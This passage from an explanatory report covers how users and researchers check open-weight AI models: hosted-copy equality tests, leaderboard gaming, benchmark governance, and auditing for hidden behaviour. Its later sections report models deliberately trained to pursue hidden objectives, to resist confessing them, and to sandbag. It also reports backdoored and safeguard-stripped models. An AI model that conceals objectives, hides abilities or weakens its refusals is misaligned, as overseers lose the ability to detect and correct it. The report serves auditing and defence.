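Shumer responded on September 10 and promised to investigate, but did not explain the discrepancy. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* reports that Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, admitted that the announced scores had not been reproducible. In October he published a post-mortem and further files, and denied ever using Claude for the hosted version. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* says that Shumer was still trying to validate the model himself. Users had shown within days that the downloaded model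 did not perform as announced, but they never proved which model the hosted version used.

### Llama 4 Maverick on a voting leaderboard

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. A version of Maverick was already in second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard. A visitor to LMArena types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick and noted that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version.

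Researchers who tried both versions noticed that the one on the leaderboard wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the downloadable one did not. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers and see the votes. It said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and it tightened its rules. LMArena also added the released version, which came 32nd.

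Meta replied that it regularly experiments with custom variants. It denied training on test questions and attributed complaints about the released model's uneven quality partly to hosts that had not finished setting it up. Both explanations may be true, but the downloadable model ranked much lower than the version Meta advertised. Meta had disclosed in its note that there were two versions, so users did not have to work this out from the answers, as they did with Reflection. A developer could mislead people about safety in the same way, by testing the refusals of one version and publishing another under the same name.

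### What a file hash can prove

A user who has the model file can check its identity directly with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. The developer publishes the string, and the user computes it from the downloaded file and compares the two. There are 2^256 possible strings, or about 10^77, so two different files will practically never match by accident.

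A match proves that the user has the same file the developer hashed, but it is no evidence that the model is safe. ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an Alibaba model, and anyone who downloads the altered file intact will get a match with that file's hash. But in the Reflection case, a match between the hash of the files Shumer tested and the hash of the download would have let users rule out a corrupted upload.

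The published hash also has to be genuine. An attacker who takes over a developer's download page can replace both the file and the hash, which is why Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend signatures that only the developer can produce. Legitimate changes to the file, such as compressing the model through quantization, also change its hash. A user who downloads a compressed version from a third party can't check it against the developer's original hash, so they have to trust whoever compressed it or repeat the compression.

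DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told Congress in 2026 how it checks AI models. According to the resulting report, as quoted by Uren (2026), the company validates model files with hashes and permits only secure file formats. Some older formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. DoorDash also treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is sensible because even a genuine model can produce harmful output.

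### What Congress learned about Chinese models in American products

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party began a joint investigation in April 2026 and published their report in November. They requested documents and briefings from the three companies involved: DoorDash, the rental platform Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

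According to the report described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only uses that cost at least $5,000 in computing. DoorDash said replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately. Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including in an assistant that handled about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts.

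Airbnb and DoorDash can hash the model files they download, but their customers have no file to check. Cursor's customers had none for Composer 2, which Anysphere offered as its own model but had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), the House committees say this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, which Anysphere then confirmed. Even with Composer 2's weights, a customer could not have found the connection by comparing hashes, because Anysphere's further training had changed the file.

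The committees could not measure how common such uses are. Chinese models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads from the leading model repository, but a download may serve millions of customers or never run. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many hosts, showing that 60% of its American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Those data leave out companies that run models on their own machines.

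One of the report's 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start, if Anysphere had filled it in honestly. The committees also want a standard for recording where a model came from.

The report is less convincing about how dangerous the models are. Uren, who agrees with its main proposal for a national programme to build American open models, calls its account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The report's warning about the limits of ordinary evaluations applies to American models as well. The committees repeat an assessment by US agencies that six leading Chinese developers had trained on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. Users can't check that claim with a hash, because a hash identifies a file and not the data used to train the model.

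### Testing a hosted copy through its answers

The user of a hosted copy sees only its answers, and the host could publish the correct hash while running something else. Comparing one answer from the host with one from the published weights proves little, because a model's output is normally partly random. A user can collect many answers from both and test whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

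Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind at Stanford University. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. The main set asked the model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the hosted copy, and as many from a reference copy of the published weights with the same settings.
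3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same character.
4. Calculate how much more the answers agree within each copy than between the two copies.
5. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and repeat the calculation. Do this many times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, conclude that the copies differ.

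Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation in step 4 is

distance = R + H − 2M,

where R is the average agreement between two answers from the reference copy, H is the average agreement between two from the hosted copy, and M is the average agreement between one from each. Suppose two reference answers agree in 20 positions on average, and so do two hosted answers. If the hosted copy is faithful, mixed pairs also agree in about 20, and the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If mixed pairs agree in only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.

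Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered by quantizing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). With ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected the alteration 77.4% of the time. A user who repeated the test with fresh answers would miss such a change both times in about 5% of cases (0.226² ≈ 0.05), though the risk of a false alarm would nearly double. The test was poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the same weights in 32 bits, but this matters less because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision.

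The test also detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It worked when the model was further trained on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. A host that retrained a model to stop refusing requests might therefore leave traces in its answers to harmless questions, although Gao and colleagues did not try this kind of training.

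### Eleven of 31 hosted copies differ

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models. They accepted a copy as faithful if its answers matched those from Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. For the two smaller models, they used programming tasks and general instructions as well as the Wikipedia passages. The table counts a copy as different if it failed on any set of prompts.

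| Host | Copies tested | Copies that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Chance can't explain these results. Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 1% per copy, so 31 faithful copies would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average.

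Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's copy of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which is a different model. Its answers were also less varied. When it continued a passage about a book three times, it gave the same publisher and year each time, while the reference copy gave three different continuations. The test can't show what Perplexity did to cause this. At the time, only Fireworks and Together disclosed changes that could affect a model's answers.

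Together had disclosed quantization but passed every test. Its tested copies may not have been quantized, or the test may have missed the effect. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, is a co-founder of Together. The paper discloses this and says he did the work as a Stanford researcher and that no host saw the results before publication. The code is public, so a sceptic can run the same test on Together's current service.

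The answers for one test cost less than a dollar, even from the most expensive host. Getting reference answers to compare them with is harder, because someone has to run the published weights. Few people have the hardware to do that for Kimi K3, and those who do have less need of a host. One well-equipped group could solve this by publishing reference answers, and Gao and colleagues released a million answers from five models. But a dishonest host could recognise a fixed set of public prompts and send only those to a faithful copy of the model, so the group publishing the answers would have to keep adding new prompts.

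### Newer tests and Moonshot's own tool

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the Stanford test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. It combines the test with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its answers. On one service, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions, and the fingerprints also pointed to a mismatch. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers collected.

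OpenAI has not published GPT-5's weights, so the reference answers had to come from its own service. This makes the comparison harder to repeat later than one based on published weights.

Moonshot released K2 Vendor Verifier, a tool for checking hosts, in September 2025, after users complained that Kimi K2 worked less reliably on some companies' servers. The verifier sends the same requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service. It compares how often the model calls an outside tool, such as a search function, and checks whether those calls are in the required format. Moonshot published results showing large differences between hosts and released the code so that others could repeat the comparison.

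Moonshot's tool is useful for companies that build agents, because a badly formatted command can stop an agent from working. But Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is judging its competitors. It compares hosts with its own service instead of the published weights, so it would count a faithful host as wrong if Moonshot's own copy had changed. The tool was not designed to test refusals, so a host could do well on it after weakening the model's safeguards.

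### When a different copy has different safeguards

A host can change a model's refusals without meaning to, for instance by quantizing the weights. Many hosts and app developers also add a filter or a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's text), and either can change which requests get an answer. A published refusal rate may therefore not describe the copy a particular customer uses, whether the evaluator tested a hosted copy, as Agarwal did with Kimi K3, or ran the model on its own servers, as CAISI did.

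Deliberate changes can be much larger. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the congressional report, testers cut the refusal rate of the newest model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. A host could offer a model altered this way under its original name, and customers who relied on the published refusal rate would be badly misinformed.

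The Wikipedia prompts in the Stanford test would not reveal a missing filter, because a filter against weapons questions would let Wikipedia passages through anyway. To check safeguards, a user has to include dangerous requests, as *Real Money, Fake Models* does with two public sets of harmful prompts. Users who send such requests can lose access to the service, as Agarwal found.

A failed test does not necessarily mean that a service is less safe. A host that adds a good filter to a model with weak refusals will fail a comparison with the published weights, although its service is safer than the downloaded model. The user has to read the answers to find out whether the copy is safer, more dangerous or only phrases things differently. The test is also a poor guide to ordinary performance. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how far apart two copies were and how much their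 scores on programming tasks differed.

### How much user reports and votes can show

Ordinary users helped in these cases mainly because there were many of them and they acted quickly. They found the problem with Reflection within days, and a single outside developer traced Composer 2 to Kimi. An official evaluator would probably not have looked at either model so soon. The users' reports were valuable because other people could check them by downloading Reflection's weights or reading the contests that LMArena published.

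Reports without that kind of support are much weaker. A user who complains that a model has become less careful may have worded the request differently, or the app may have a new system prompt. People also report surprising answers more often than ordinary ones, so the number of complaints can't be turned into a failure rate. Reassuring reports can mislead too, because a user may try too few requests to see a failure. If a copy complies with 5% of dangerous requests, a user who tries 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no failures (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

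One advantage of LMArena votes over complaints is that visitors don't see the models' names until they have voted. But the voters are whoever visits the site, and they choose their own questions. Maverick's emojis also suggest that style can win votes. Few visitors are likely to prefer a refusal to an answer, so a developer who trains a model to win votes may have a reason to weaken its safeguards.

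Organised voting can also shift a close ranking. Suppose two models have each won 1,000 of 2,000 contests against each other, and supporters of one add 100 votes for it. On the chess-style scale, its lead becomes

400 × log10(1,100 / 1,000) ≈ 17 points.

Votes from a model's supporters could move it up several places where ratings are close. Hiding the models' names from voters makes this harder, but supporters may recognise a model by its style or get it to reveal who made it. LMArena can look for suspicious voting patterns, but other users can't unless it publishes the data.

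Users without the hardware to run a large model can offer better evidence than a complaint by sending the same prompts to two hosts several times, with the same settings, and publishing all the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, at least one host has changed something, but the user will need the published weights to find out which.

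## Who writes, runs and corrects shared benchmarks

Most people who compare models use benchmarks that someone else wrote, so a mistake in a popular benchmark can mislead thousands of people. For example, Hugging Face ranked open models for months using a mathematics test that marked some correct answers wrong.

### From a harm to a score

Suppose a charity wants to find out which models would help criminals defraud elderly people. To turn this question into a benchmark, it would:

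1. Define the harm. Writing a fake message from a bank would count as help, but explaining a common scam to a worried relative would not.
2. Write the tasks, preferably with people who have seen real cases.
3. Try the tasks on several models, rewrite the ambiguous ones and drop those that don't tell the models apart.
4. Set the grading. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but free text needs a person or another model, and the charity should check a model's grades against people's.
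5. Publish the tasks, or keep some or all of them private.

Open weights help most with the trial runs and the grading. The charity can run a downloaded model hundreds of times without paying for each answer, and no company can cut it off, as OpenAI did to Ajay Agarwal during his audit of Kimi K3. The downloaded model also stays the same, so if it consistently answers differently after the charity rewrites a task, the new wording is the likely cause. A company may change a hosted model between two runs, and Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* gives this as one reason why nobody can reproduce some scores.

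If the grading model is open-weight too, a critic can regrade the same answers with it years later. Agarwal used closed graders, so nobody will be able to repeat his grading once the companies withdraw them.

Open weights help little with the first two steps, which depend on knowing how the harm happens. They can also introduce bias during the trial runs. If the charity tries every task on one free model and keeps the tasks it fails, that model will look worse than models the charity never tried.

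### Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023, Hugging Face staff tried to compare several published models and found it nearly impossible, according to the company's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*. Developers had published scores without the code used to produce them, or had used whatever prompts and settings suited their own model. The staff set up the Open LLM Leaderboard to give every model the same questions in the same order, using the Evaluation Harness, free testing software from the research group EleutherAI.

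People could submit their own open models to Hugging Face's leaderboard. Hugging Face ran them on eight H100 processors and published the scores, the answers to each question and the command for repeating the test. Users could flag a model they distrusted, and the leaderboard showed the flag in the model's name. About 300,000 people a month used and took part in the leaderboard.

The leaderboard's first version had six tests, mainly of knowledge and reasoning. The closest to a safety test was TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common falsehoods. Hugging Face replaced all six in June 2024, apparently because scores had levelled off; its announcement was titled *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The new tests were also meant to be harder to game, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. They covered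 areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions, so a high rank was no evidence about a model's safeguards.

The second version also corrected for guessing. *Technical review of the latest changes in the OpenLLM leaderboard* explains that it counted random guessing as 0 and a perfect result as 100, which amounts to

adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance).

A model that gets 40% on a test with four choices per question, where chance is 25%, has an adjusted score of 20. The same 40% on a test with ten choices gives 33.

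So many people submitted slight variations of the same model that Hugging Face let users vote on which ones to test next. Its staff also handpicked a list of models from reputable organisations. Some users called the voting system broken and wanted limits on people who submitted quick mixtures of existing models.

In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why an Alibaba model had such an odd mathematics score. Someone on Reddit had read the raw answers and found that the leaderboard had counted some correct ones as invalid. The leaderboard's team replied that the model did not follow the format of the examples in the prompt and Meta's Llama 3.1 had the same problem.

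In February 2025, Hugging Face regraded 3,751 models with better software, as it announced in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Users could diagnose the grading fault because Hugging Face had published the raw answers. With only the final scores, they might have noticed something odd but could not have found the cause.

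A month later Hugging Face retired the leaderboard, after testing over 11,000 models. A staff member, burtenshaw, recommended several specialised leaderboards run by other groups and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. One user objected that those leaderboards listed only the big providers' models, so people who trained their own had nowhere to compare them. Quazim0t0, an amateur who had reached 112th place, asked how to test models privately. Amateurs could still run the Evaluation Harness on their own machines, but they no longer got an independent score.

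### Scores that anyone can submit

In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, which collects scores that other people report. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), the owner of a benchmark publishes its tasks and settings in a standard format. Anyone can then propose a score for any model, with a link to a paper or test logs. The benchmark's page combines the scores into a ranking, and scores from outsiders carry a "community" label.

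People can submit mistaken or invented scores, so readers need a way to tell which to trust. According to *Evaluation Results*, Hugging Face labels a score "verified" only if the test was run with Inspect on Hugging Face's own computing service. A score without the label may be just as accurate, but readers have to check the logs themselves, if the submitter has linked to any.

Developers can reject a proposed score or hide it on their model's page. A company could therefore hide a nonprofit's finding that its model never refuses dangerous requests. The site keeps a history of changes, but few people choosing a model will check it.

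Hugging Face also decides which benchmarks qualify. It started with four, and OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) combines 11. They cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, vision, agents and language, but there is no safety category. Hugging Face concedes that the new system won't stop developers from training on test questions, but it lets readers see who reported a score and when.

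### Inspect and its collection of tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created Inspect, the free testing software that CAISI and Agarwal both used, and develops it with Meridian Labs. UK AISI says Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect.

In 2024 the institute helped launch Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests. Organisations had been writing separate versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and meant few outsiders reviewed the code. The collection grew to more than 70 tests by mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026.

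Volunteers mostly converted published benchmarks to run in Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how groups of five to ten engineers did this over five weeks. They planned each conversion, checked one another's code and read the logs to make sure a person or a leading model could complete the tasks. They then compared their results with the originals and investigated any difference of more than 5%. These differences were fairly common because benchmarks were often published without their exact settings.

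To save money, volunteers often ran only 10 to 20% of a benchmark, or as much as $100 would buy. A sample that small may be too noisy for a 5% limit. If a model's true score is 50% and a volunteer runs 100 tasks, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. A perfect conversion would then differ from the true score by more than 5 points about a third of the time, and a faulty one could easily pass. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

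They also criticise leaderboards that rank models by average score without a margin of error, and recommend comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 128, so A leads by 6 percentage points. If the calculation treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for that lead is about −3 to 15 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

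But suppose the models agree on most questions, with only A correct on 20 and only B correct on 8. Score each question 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.37, so the margin is

1.96 × 0.37 / √200 ≈ 0.05,

and the interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. A is probably better after all. The margin is smaller because both models faced the same easy and hard questions. Readers can do this calculation only if the tester publishes the individual answers, which Agarwal had not done for K3's knowledge tests.

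The maintainers of Inspect Evals decided which benchmarks to include. Their *Technical Contribution Guide* favours work from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations. It generally rules out tests that one person designed and nobody else has published or adopted. These rules keep out many poor tests, but the charity's new fraud benchmark would also have been a low priority.

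On May 8, 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Its *About the Register* explains that the single package had become too hard to maintain and that thorough quality checks discouraged contributors. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories, and the register points to one exact version. Automatic checks confirm that the version exists, and Anthropic's Claude checks that the description is accurate and that the code doesn't do anything harmful, such as stealing passwords. Contributors can appeal, and a maintainer can overrule Claude. Unknown authors can now get a test listed more easily, but users have to judge its quality themselves.

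It has become harder for outsiders to correct the older tests. In May the maintainers welcomed bug fixes from anyone, but by late September they accepted code only from people they had approved in advance. This rule was still in force in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on November 23. People without approval can report a fault and upload logs as evidence, and the maintainers decide how serious it is.

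### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark for safeguards, in December 2024. A working group of company staff, academics and others developed it to cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and child sexual exploitation. The English version has about 24,000 prompts, half in a practice set for developers and half in a hidden set for official results. MLCommons has published a sample of the practice prompts for anyone to use.

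A group of models grades the answers, and each tested system gets an overall grade from Poor to Excellent. A system gets the top grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. The other grades depend on a comparison with reference models, so a system graded "Good" is roughly as safe as those models but may not be safe enough for a particular use, such as a children's app.

MLCommons could use the two sets to look for signs that a developer had trained on the practice prompts. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the practice prompts and 3% of the hidden ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, the standard error of the difference is

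√(0.02 × 0.98 / 12,000 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 12,000) ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points. The one-point gap is five times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer may have trained on the practice prompts, unless the hidden ones are simply harder.

### Tests in other languages

In 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes published a joint test of how well safeguards work in different languages. Singapore led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU took part. They tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

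The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A model and human reviewers both assessed the answers. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, which an English-only test would have missed. The model's grading was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so a tester who relied on it alone could mistake a grading error for a weak safeguard. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to local circumstances, since a request to steal an American social security number, for instance, means little in Kenya.

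Speakers of a language can also write their own benchmarks. IrokoBench (2024) came largely from researchers in Masakhane, a grassroots network that works on technology for African languages. Human translators put questions on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge into more than a dozen of these languages. Models scored much lower in them than in English or French, and the best open-weight model scored well below the best closed one. IrokoBench measures ability, not safeguards, but a model that understands Hausa poorly may also fail to recognise a dangerous request in it.

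The French government's compar:IA service collects people's preferences between models' answers, mostly in French, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Like votes on LMArena, these preferences provide little information about safety.

### Checking whether a model has seen the questions

With open weights, a tester can look for evidence that a benchmark was in a model's training data. Yonatan Oren and colleagues at Stanford University described one such test in 2023, based on the order of the questions. A model trained on the benchmark file many times may have learned which question follows which, and so predict the listed order better than a shuffled one. If the questions were listed in no particular order, a model that was not trained on the file should show no such difference.

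Multiplying the probabilities that a model assigns to each token in a text gives the likelihood of the whole text. To run the test:

1. Calculate the likelihood of the benchmark in its published order.
2. Shuffle the questions at random k times, and calculate the likelihood of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as likely as the published one. Call this number s.
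4. Calculate p = (1 + s) / (k + 1).

The table gives results for 99 shuffles.

| Shuffled versions at least as likely as the published order | p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| 49 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| 99 | 100/100 = 1.00 |

If the model treats the published order like any other, that order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It would come first by luck about once in 100 tests, so a p of 0.01 is fairly strong evidence that the model has seen the file. But someone who checks 100 clean benchmarks should expect about one such result. With 999 shuffles, p can go as low as 0.001.

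A high p-value doesn't show that a model was never trained on the benchmark's questions. The training data may have included them only once, in a different order, or as a paraphrase or translation. A developer who wants to cheat can also shuffle the questions before training on them. The test can also give a false positive if the benchmark's writers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, because a sorted list is easier to predict than a shuffled one. Even a correct positive doesn't show how much training on the questions raised the model's score.

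The test requires the probabilities a model assigns to text the tester chooses, but many hosts of closed models provide probabilities only for the model's own answers, or none at all.

### Public and hidden questions

Outsiders can correct a public benchmark, but models can also learn its answers during training. Keeping the benchmark secret makes this harder, but users then have to trust its owner to write fair questions, give every model the same ones and grade the answers properly. The fault in Hugging Face's mathematics grading might have lasted much longer if the questions and answers had been secret, as they are for CAISI's PortBench.

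When a model's weights are open, the owner of a private test can run it without showing the questions to the model's developer, as CAISI did. Sharing the questions safely among testers is harder. Abbas and colleagues report that each research group restricts access in its own way and that there is no standard, trusted procedure, so Inspect Evals has had difficulty getting results on private tests.

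The owner of a hidden benchmark could prove that it hadn't changed the questions by publishing a hash of the question file before testing and the questions themselves when it retired the benchmark. Anyone could then check the questions against the hash and look for mistakes. But people would already have relied on the scores by then. To find mistakes sooner, the owner could let a few outside experts read the questions in confidence.

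### Who has influence

Funders affect which tests exist and how well they work. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, managed Inspect Evals in 2025, and UK AISI paid for most of the upkeep. Arcadia asked for enough money to employ the equivalent of three full-time staff, but that autumn it got enough for 1.2. It then raised $50,000 in private grants to cover the gap.

CAISI, METR and UK AISI itself were using the collection at the time, and government staff had complained of tests that crashed or failed without anyone noticing. A public institute can spend far more on running a test than anyone spends on checking that it works. Marius Hobbhahn, who contributed $10,000, thought a large funder should give hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Founders Pledge, which directs donations, argues that CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office need outside expertise even for their basic work.

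Developers have influence over a benchmark when it depends on their cooperation. LMArena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Even if ten versions are equally good, the highest of their ratings will probably be too high. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average.

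Willison called this a classic example of gaming a leaderboard. He also pointed out that some of the researchers who criticised the practice had entered Cohere's open-weight models themselves, so they had an interest in the outcome. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. New votes should correct the rating, but the company may already have gained publicity from the initial score.

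Hugging Face has influence because it hosts most of this material and decides which benchmarks appear in its rankings and which scores count as verified. It had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). In September 2026, The Next Web reported that NVIDIA had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. NVIDIA sells the processors that most of these models run on and publishes its own models. As the owner, it could favour its own products without changing any scores, by promoting benchmarks on which they do well.

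Other groups could copy the public benchmarks and scores to a new site, and anyone with enough hardware could download the models and rerun the tests. Persuading Hugging Face's users to move would be much harder. When the Open LLM Leaderboard closed, its software and results remained available, but no single replacement took over its role for amateur developers.

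## Auditors look for hidden behaviour in weights and training data

A model can do well on every benchmark and still misbehave in situations the benchmarks don't cover. Its developer may have trained it to favour one country's interests, or someone may have added a backdoor, as ProjectDiscovery did to a small Alibaba model. Anyone who downloads the weights can look for hidden behaviour like this, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is clean.

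Researchers measure how often auditors miss hidden behaviours by running auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Auditors have found many planted behaviours, but no method has been reliable enough to show that a model has no hidden behaviours.

### Four teams search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), teams that didn't know the objective then tested the model's behaviour, analysed its training data and used interpretability tools, which help people understand what a model's activations represent.

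Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This contrast could be due to chance, because only one team failed. If access made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the failing team was the one without access.

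People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh repeatedly, so Anthropic gave them the same puzzle. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it in 13% of runs, often failing because it stuck to its first theory. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87^4).

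Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agents' success, which supports the result from the human teams. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking the model. The agents might do worse on a new puzzle, because Anthropic used this one both to develop and to test them.

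Anthropic later released an open-source replication of the model, so outsiders can try the search themselves. But someone auditing an ordinary open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, would have access to its activations but not its training data.

### AuditBench compares the auditors' tools

To find out which tools work, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, others invent sources on AI safety, and others give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

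The team taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, from sample conversations and from documents describing it. It then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other, which gives 56 versions in all. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, but the models and software are public, so other groups can test their own tools on the models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

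| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in bulk | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in bulk | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in bulk | The agent writes the start of an answer and the model finishes it | 51.6% |
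| The same three tools, without bulk prompts | The agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads test conversations collected by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the bulk versions, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. This made a large difference because the agent used the tools badly on its own. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

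The three best tools need only black-box access. But many companies that host models accept only ordinary conversations, which can rule out text completion or user sampling. Anyone who runs the weights can use both, so open weights can help even an auditor who never looks at the activations.

Tools that use the activations gave mixed results. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent perform slightly worse. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features people can interpret. On one model, it helped the agent detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, but with bulk text completion the agent detected it in 15.

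Honesty steering did worst because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. A skilled person might have been harder to mislead, so the low scores may partly reflect the agent's limits.

The models that were hardest to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who wanted to hide something would have good reason to use these training methods.

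These rates affect how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the audit detects such behaviour with probability d and never accuses a clean model, the chance that remains after it finds nothing is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

The chance falls from 10% to about 4.5% with the best tool (d = 0.58), but only to about 8% with the average rate on the hardest models (d = 0.222). Both estimates overstate the drop, because an agent that makes ten guesses about every model will produce many false positives.

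### Models that hide their abilities

AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run mainly by UK AISI, that included both clean models and models that were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests.

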